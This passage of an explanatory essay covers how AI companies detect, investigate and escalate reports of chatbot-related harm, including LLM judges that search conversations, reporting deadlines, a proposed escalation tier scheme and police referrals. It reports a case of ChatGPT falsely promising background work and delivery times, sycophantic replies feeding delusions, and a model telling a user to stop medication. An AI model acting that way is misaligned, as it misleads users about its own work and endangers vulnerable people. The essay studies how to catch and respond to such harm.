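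The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and it can't show that users would have rated a more careful reply lower. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. More than 95% of the software's ratings were within one level of a person's, but there were only four levels, so a "moderate" that should have been "severe" would still fall within that margin. The study also examined each conversation alone, so it might miss a user whose beliefs grew a little stranger in each of 30 short conversations.

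OpenAI has tried searching for unhappy users instead. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, assess whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause the change, quote the evidence and group similar problems. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

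Sheahan doesn't give the rates behind that ratio, and the method's usefulness depends heavily on them. If the usual rate is 1%, only two of every 100 conversations with a worsening mood contain a breach, but if it is 30%, 60 do.

The judges also rated each problem's severity from 0, meaning no misbehaviour, to 7, the most severe. On a test set with expert ratings, GPT-5 judged severity more accurately than the older o3, and o3 did better than the still older o1. The models ranked in the same order on F1 score, which combines precision and recall. However, bad behaviour was more common in the test set than it is in real conversations. When bad behaviour is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what gets flagged, so the judges would probably be less precise in everyday use.

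Even so, they found one case in which ChatGPT had repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and given delivery times, although it could not work that way. The user waited for hours before ChatGPT admitted this. The judge identified the promises as false from ChatGPT's own contradictions. This kind of search could find false promises like those ChatGPT made to Brooks and the user in Pennsylvania, even if neither had complained.

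A judge that looks for upset users can penalise good replies and miss dangerous ones. In another of Sheahan's examples, a user who had felt a strong earthquake rightly objected when ChatGPT kept insisting that there was no evidence of one nearby. But a deluded user may object just as strongly when a chatbot correctly says that there is no evidence of a plot. If the judge treats that objection as proof of an error, it will penalise the model for the reply the company wants. The judge can also overlook users whose delusions make them feel wonderful, at least until something goes wrong. A company therefore needs to search directly for dangerous replies, as Sharma and colleagues did, as well as for unhappy users.

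Both kinds of search leave people out. OpenAI's judges examined only conversations whose users let the company use their data to improve its models, and people who fear surveillance may be especially likely to refuse. Ana can still read such a person's conversation if they report harm, give permission and haven't deleted it, but the search won't find them before they report. Phang and colleagues also left out conversations that weren't in English, as did Moore and colleagues.

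### The privacy cost of reading

Many users don't realise that people may be reading what they write to a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the replies. OpenAI wanted the ratings to improve the model, partly by making it less sycophantic, not to investigate complaints. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

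This reporting affects how a company should answer someone like Hebert, who believed that OpenAI was watching him. A support agent who told him that no human ever reads conversations would be wrong, and if Hebert later read Cox's article, he would have good reason to distrust everything else the agent wrote. The agent could say that staff or contractors read some conversations to improve the product, that this is different from following a particular person, and that nobody is coming to his house.

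Checking a harm report can intrude on privacy more than Project Lily does, because the company usually has to know whose conversation it is. Before anyone reads the man's conversation, Ana should tell him who will read it and which days they will cover. She can start with 3 May and ask him again if she needs more. The company should also record every employee who opens the file, so that it can answer truthfully if he asks who has read it.

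Software can reduce how much people have to read. Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations without anybody reading them. Sharma and colleagues had a language model summarise groups of similar conversations, so that researchers could see patterns without viewing individual users' messages. But they noticed during development that the summaries did not always match the conversations. That may be acceptable in a study of general trends, but if a man complains about a particular sentence, somebody has to read it.

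Permission is harder to get when the reporter is not the user. The mother in Utah could not consent for her adult son, and asking him might make him angry with her or lead him to delete the conversation. Doe's former partner would hardly have agreed to let OpenAI read his conversations about her. The company could first run classifiers on the account without showing anyone the text, then have a trained reviewer read only the flagged passages. If the classifiers flag nothing but the reporter describes an immediate danger, the reviewer should still look at the account, because classifiers miss things and a relative may have seen something the user never typed about.

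## How fast should a report be escalated, and to whom?

Checking a report against the log can take days, and the man who stopped taking his pills may not have that long. Ana may have to escalate his report to people with more authority or expertise, inside or outside the company, before she knows whether the chatbot wrote what he says it did.

### Deadlines in existing law

Several sets of rules tell companies how quickly to report harm to the authorities:

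| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit | Does serious harm to one person count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug rules | The company receives a report of a serious, unexpected reaction | 15 days | Yes |
| EU drug rules | The company learns of a suspected reaction | 15 days if serious, 90 if not | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider learns of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or disrupted critical infrastructure | Yes, but only if the AI system is "high-risk" |
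| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 15 days for serious harm to health; 10 for a death | Probably |
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Rarely |

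California's law mainly concerns disasters. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. A single death can also count as a critical safety incident if the developer lost control of the model, but a chatbot flattering someone into a delusion is probably not a loss of control in that sense. The final version of New York's law follows California's closely.

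Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident can be the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health. But the reporting duty in Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't one. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in some cases until December 2027. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is more relevant to chatbots. Its 15-day reporting limit covers serious harm to mental as well as physical health. If someone reported that a chatbot had contributed to a psychotic episode that put a user in hospital, the company would have a hard time arguing that the harm was not serious, but it could still argue that its model did not contribute.

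All these deadlines are for informing an authority, and none is for answering the person who made the report. California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. It sets no deadline for handling an individual's complaint.

In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to publish timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs, to handle mental health incidents as openly as security breaches, and to notify users who had been exposed. But they let the companies choose the time limits, and the letter was not binding. In its April 2026 account of how it handles dangerous conversations, OpenAI says it aims to revoke access "immediately" once it finds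 a bannable offence, but gives no time limit for a reviewer to open the case.

### Four tiers: a proposal

An AI company could group reports by the harm they may involve and set its own time limit for escalating each group. The times below are a proposal based on judgement, because nobody has tested such limits on harm reports.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Time limit | Owner | When the case can close |
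|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present danger | Someone may die or be badly hurt within days | A person reads it within 1 hour, day or night, and acts within 4 | Duty safety officer, with a clinician on call | Someone confirms that the person is safe, or an outside service takes over |
| Severe harm to one person | A psychiatric admission, a suicide attempt or a lost home, with no sign of danger now | Reply within 1 day; findings within 15 | A named investigator | The investigator has checked the log and told the reporter the result |
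| Repeated pattern | Three independent reports of the same behaviour, or a dangerous reply that engineers can reproduce | Confirm or reject within 2 days; decide on a fix within 7 | A manager who can change or withdraw the model | Tests show that the behaviour has stopped, or the investigation finds no fault |
| Routine | Everything else | 30 days | Support staff | The reporter has an answer, and staff have recorded the allegation |

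The table doesn't include the reporter's credibility. Credibility may affect which of two equally serious reports an investigator opens first, but it shouldn't move a report about present danger into the routine queue. If a company is unsure which tier a report belongs in, it should start with the more urgent one, since a reviewer can usually downgrade the report within minutes. A second person should approve any downgrade from the present-danger tier.

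The same report can open two cases, one about the person and one about the model, and the company must not close the case about the model just because it has closed the one about the person. If the person dies, the company will also have legal deadlines to meet, which is another reason to start investigating before anyone has established the cause.

The clock should start when the message reaches the company by any route, including when a user asks the chatbot to pass on a complaint, as Brooks did.

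The closing condition for present danger is the hardest to meet, because the person may not answer. The duty officer shouldn't be able to close the case just by emailing a crisis number. If nobody can reach the person, the officer should try any contact the person has named and consider calling local emergency services. The officer should close the case without an answer only if a colleague agrees that no reasonable step is left.

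### How to judge danger in a deluded person's messages

How strange a belief is doesn't reliably predict danger. A woman who writes that ChatGPT has shown her the true shape of the universe may be deluded but safe. A man who writes that he must get his daughter away from an impostor by Friday is much more alarming, even if his letter is polite and otherwise about a refund.

A reviewer also shouldn't wait for a threat before escalating a report. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked prominent public figures in the United States, or approached them intending to, between 1949 and the mid-1990s. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police. Reviewers should give more weight to threats from a former partner, as in a case like Doe's, because these more often precede violence.

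The United Kingdom has a unit that specialises in letters from deluded people to public figures. The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, founded in 2006, assesses people who write obsessively to politicians and the royal family or try to approach them. Its police officers work in the same office as National Health Service psychiatrists, psychologists and nurses. The police can look up previous incidents and the clinicians can speak to the person's doctor, so the centre can often arrange treatment without arresting anyone.

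In 2010 David James and colleagues reported on 100 cases that the centre had judged to be of moderate or high concern. Eighty-six of these people had a psychotic illness. Local services admitted 57 to hospital, and community teams took on another 26. So most of them needed care they had not been getting, and their letters brought them to a doctor's attention. A later study of 100 cases found fewer worrying letters and approaches in the year after the centre stepped in than in the year before.

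That comparison probably makes the centre look more effective than it is. People come to its notice when their behaviour is at its worst, so many would have calmed down somewhat without any help, and the study had no untreated group to show how many. The 86% figure also covers people the centre had already judged worrying, so it can't be used to estimate how dangerous people with psychosis are in general. Most people with psychosis never attack anyone, and they are more likely to hurt themselves than a stranger.

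An AI company can't section a patient or read medical records, but it can borrow the centre's habit of having people with different training look at the same message. A reviewer and a clinician could go through questions like these:

- What does the belief require the person to do, and to whom?
- Have they mentioned a target, a place or a deadline?
- Have they acted on it yet, for example by travelling, getting a weapon or saying goodbye?
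- Have they stopped sleeping, eating, taking medication or seeing their family?
- Is the chatbot encouraging the plan?

The answers to the first three questions distinguish a belief from a plan. If the messages don't answer them, the reviewer can ask, "What do you feel you need to do about this?" The reviewer can also safely ask whether someone is thinking of suicide, since research has found no sign that asking makes people more suicidal.

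A reviewer who sees only the latest message may miss a plan that developed over weeks. ChatGPT can miss the same kind of context when it replies, so in May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier worrying conversations that the model can use for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI describes them as a way to improve replies, not as evidence for reviewers. Reviewers who are given such notes should use them to find the original messages and read those before calling anyone.

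### One report, hour by hour

Suppose the email from the man who stopped his pills arrives at 2:10 on a Wednesday morning. Software puts it in the present-danger tier because he has stopped his medication and isn't sleeping. The mission and the lawyer don't affect the tier.

At 2:40 Ana, the night duty officer, reads the email and replies. He answers at 3:15: "Yes, read it. I'm driving to your head office tonight to collect my instructions. My sister thinks I'm ill but she'll see."

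Ana calls the clinician. The man plans to drive to the office by a deadline, and he shouldn't be driving after three nights without sleep. The clinician thinks he is most likely to hurt himself or someone on the road. A reviewer who looks only for violence might miss this danger, because the man seems friendly and has made no threat. Ana asks him not to drive, tells him that no instructions are waiting at the office, and asks for his sister's number. He sends it, and at 3:50 Ana phones her to say that he has contacted the company, is planning to drive, and sounds as if he needs a doctor today. Ana doesn't read out his messages, because his sister doesn't need them to help. Ana also tells the office's security staff that an unwell visitor may arrive, and asks them to call her before calling the police.

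If he had refused to give a number and set off anyway, Ana would have had to call the emergency services, and would have asked for a mental health team if the area had one. If he had written that staff were holding his instructions hostage and that he was bringing a knife, she should have called the police at once.

The sister calls back at 11:00 to say he is with his doctor. Ana can now close the danger case, nearly nine hours after the email arrived, but she still has to open two more. An investigator has until the next day to confirm that someone is looking into the harm he reported, and 15 days to give him the findings. Engineers replay the conversation, and the model tells him to stop his medication in 4 of 32 attempts. They pass this result to the manager responsible for the model without waiting for two more complaints, and the manager has a week to decide on a fix. The company's lawyers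 get a copy of the file because he mentioned a lawyer, but they can't close any of the cases. Ana emails him before 5 p.m. on Thursday, as she promised.

### OpenAI and the police

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to intend to harm others, and that it could block their accounts, according to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. If the reviewers found an imminent threat, the company might contact the police. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI did not automatically refer suicidal users to the police, to respect their privacy.

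On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's account the previous June over worrying conversations, but had not told the police because it thought the activity fell below its threshold for doing so. *OpenAI Bows to Canadian Pressure Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting Failures* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar got round the ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police released the name. OpenAI had found the first account through its own monitoring, not a harm report, but staff face the same decision about whether to tell the police when a relative writes in.

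Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and threatened to legislate if it did not change its procedures, according to The Logic. OpenAI then wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, that under its new rules it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if the account were discovered today. The new rules no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI makes a referral. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when it had made the change.

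In 2025 OpenAI said that it might contact the police if a threat was imminent. In April 2026 it wrote that it notifies them when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording is similar, so the main difference is how much evidence its reviewers need before they call a threat imminent, and outsiders can't check that from the rule.

A company that lowers its threshold should review the cases it dismissed under the old one. Tumbler Ridge Lines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon* reports Solomon's statement that Sam Altman agreed to this at a meeting on 4 March. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when BetaKit asked, according to the news site's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

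OpenAI also lacked contact details for the RCMP. The day after the shooting, its staff met a representative of British Columbia's government to discuss a possible Canadian office, as arranged weeks earlier. The province says they did not mention that the company might have evidence. Global News reports that OpenAI asked the province for the RCMP's details the following day and that an official passed on the request. The company has since promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Any company that might need to report an emergency should find the right contact details beforehand, at least for the countries where most of its users live.

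It's unclear whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. Police had already been to the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them to their owner. The case is also a misleading guide to how useful referrals usually are, because the public has heard about one banned account whose owner went on to kill, but not about the banned accounts whose owners hurt nobody. A reviewer in 2025 had to judge all of these accounts without knowing which owners would become violent.

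Referrals to law enforcement are now fairly common. OpenAI made more than 200 between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company says they are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of these figures.

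### When escalation does harm

Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man in Florida with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, came to believe that a conscious being called Juliet lived inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. In April 2025 he punched his father, Kent, who called the police. Alex took a kitchen knife and said he would make the officers shoot him. Kent called again to explain that his son was mentally ill and to ask the police to bring non-lethal weapons. When they arrived, Alex ran at them with the knife, and they shot him dead (Kashmir Hill, New York Times, June 2025).

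Kent Taylor had good reason to call the police, since his son had already been violent. He was about as well informed as a caller can be and asked for the right thing, but he could not control what happened once armed officers arrived. About one in five people US police have shot dead in the past decade showed signs of mental illness. An AI company employee would know far less about the person and the house than Taylor did.

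Because a police visit is riskier than a telephone call, it should require a higher chance of violence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a visit prevents half of the serious harm that would otherwise happen but causes serious harm in one visit out of 200. A call from a crisis worker prevents only a quarter but causes serious harm once in 10,000 calls. If p is the chance of serious harm when nobody steps in, and all serious harms count equally, the net benefits are:

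police visit: 0.5p − 0.005

crisis call: 0.25p − 0.0001

The call does more good than harm when p is above 0.04%, and the police visit does when p is above 1%. But the visit is better than the call only when p is above about 2%. Between 1% and 2%, sending the police would be better than doing nothing but worse than calling. Nobody knows the true figures for people in a chatbot-related crisis, and they surely differ between a town with a good mobile crisis team and one with none. The order of the thresholds would change only if calling were more dangerous than it seems or police visits were much safer.

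Suicidal users are the clearest case for choosing the gentler option first. OpenAI estimates that there are more than a million of them a week. No police force could visit them all, and for most, a visit from armed officers would be the wrong kind of help.

OpenAI has created some alternatives. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's and OpenAI's reviewers see possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification, without sharing the conversation. In April 2026 it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom it would notify when the user might need support. This would have suited the man with the sister. It works less well for someone who has no one to name, or whose delusion now includes the person they named when they were calmer. Before notifying the contact, a reviewer should check what the user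 has recently written about them, because the user may now fear or be angry with that person.

Escalation can also ruin the life of someone who would never have hurt anyone. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If he was planning a murder, the referral may have saved a child. But if a court sees only half of the conversation, it can't tell whether he was making a plan, writing a story or following the chatbot's suggestions. A company that refers someone to the police should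 send enough of both sides of the conversation to show the context.

US law lets a provider give the authorities a customer's messages without waiting for a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency puts somebody in danger of death or serious injury. Lawyers disagree about whether the statute, written in 1986 for email and data storage, covers conversations with a chatbot. The statute doesn't require disclosure in these emergencies, so the company still has to decide whether to hand over the messages.

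Someone with a grudge can also use a false report to send the police to a man's house, as pranksters do with emergency calls. If the company forwards the accusation, the police may take it more seriously than if the accuser had called them directly, because it seems to come from a company that can read the man's conversations. The company should tell the police what it found in the log and what it has only heard from the accuser. If it has found nothing and the accuser fears for their safety, it can usually suggest that the accuser call the police directly.

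People will also write less freely if they expect the company to call the police. Someone who believes that OpenAI is persecuting them, or who has been forced into treatment before, may decide not to report a dangerous reply. The reporting form should explain in a sentence or two when the company contacts other people and whom it contacts first. This explanation may discourage some people from reporting, but without it, others would learn about the policy from a police officer and have more reason to feel betrayed.

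One way to reduce these risks is to let somebody other than the police or the company assess reports. After Tumbler Ridge, Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts decide whether flagged conversations needed a referral, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. A body like the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre could do this well because it could combine the conversation with medical and police records that the company should never see. But this would give a public agency access to private conversations, so a country would need strict rules on what companies could send it.

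### Enough people to meet the deadlines

A one-hour limit doesn't help if nobody is free to read the reports. According to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI's review team is overstretched and has millions of messages to search.

Hiring just enough reviewers for the average day would not solve the problem, because reports arrive in clusters. Suppose a team can handle 10 present-danger reports an hour. If reports arrive at random and some take longer than others, the simplest standard model of a queue gives these waits:

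| Reports per hour | How busy the team is | Average wait | Share that wait over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | 0.3% |
| 7 | 70% | 14 minutes | 3.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 33% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 58% |

If r reports arrive each hour and the team can handle c, the average wait in hours is r / (c × (c − r)), which grows very quickly as r approaches c. A team that is busy 90% of the time would miss the one-hour limit for a third of the people in danger. To meet the limit, reviewers have to be free of urgent cases for a good part of each shift, and they can use that time for investigations that can wait. A news story about chatbots and suicide could make the limit harder to meet by doubling the number of reports overnight.

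A separate team for reports of present danger also keeps a flood of other complaints from delaying the urgent ones. But the company has to keep staff on the other tiers too. Investigators who are called away to urgent work each night won't finish the 15-day cases, some of which involve a fault that is putting new people in danger every day.

Managers under pressure to meet a deadline may only appear to meet it, by counting an automatic reply as a response or moving cases to a slower tier. The company can guard against this by measuring the time until a person reads the report, and by having somebody outside the team reread a random sample of downgraded cases each week. If many of those cases should have stayed in their original tier, the team needs more people.
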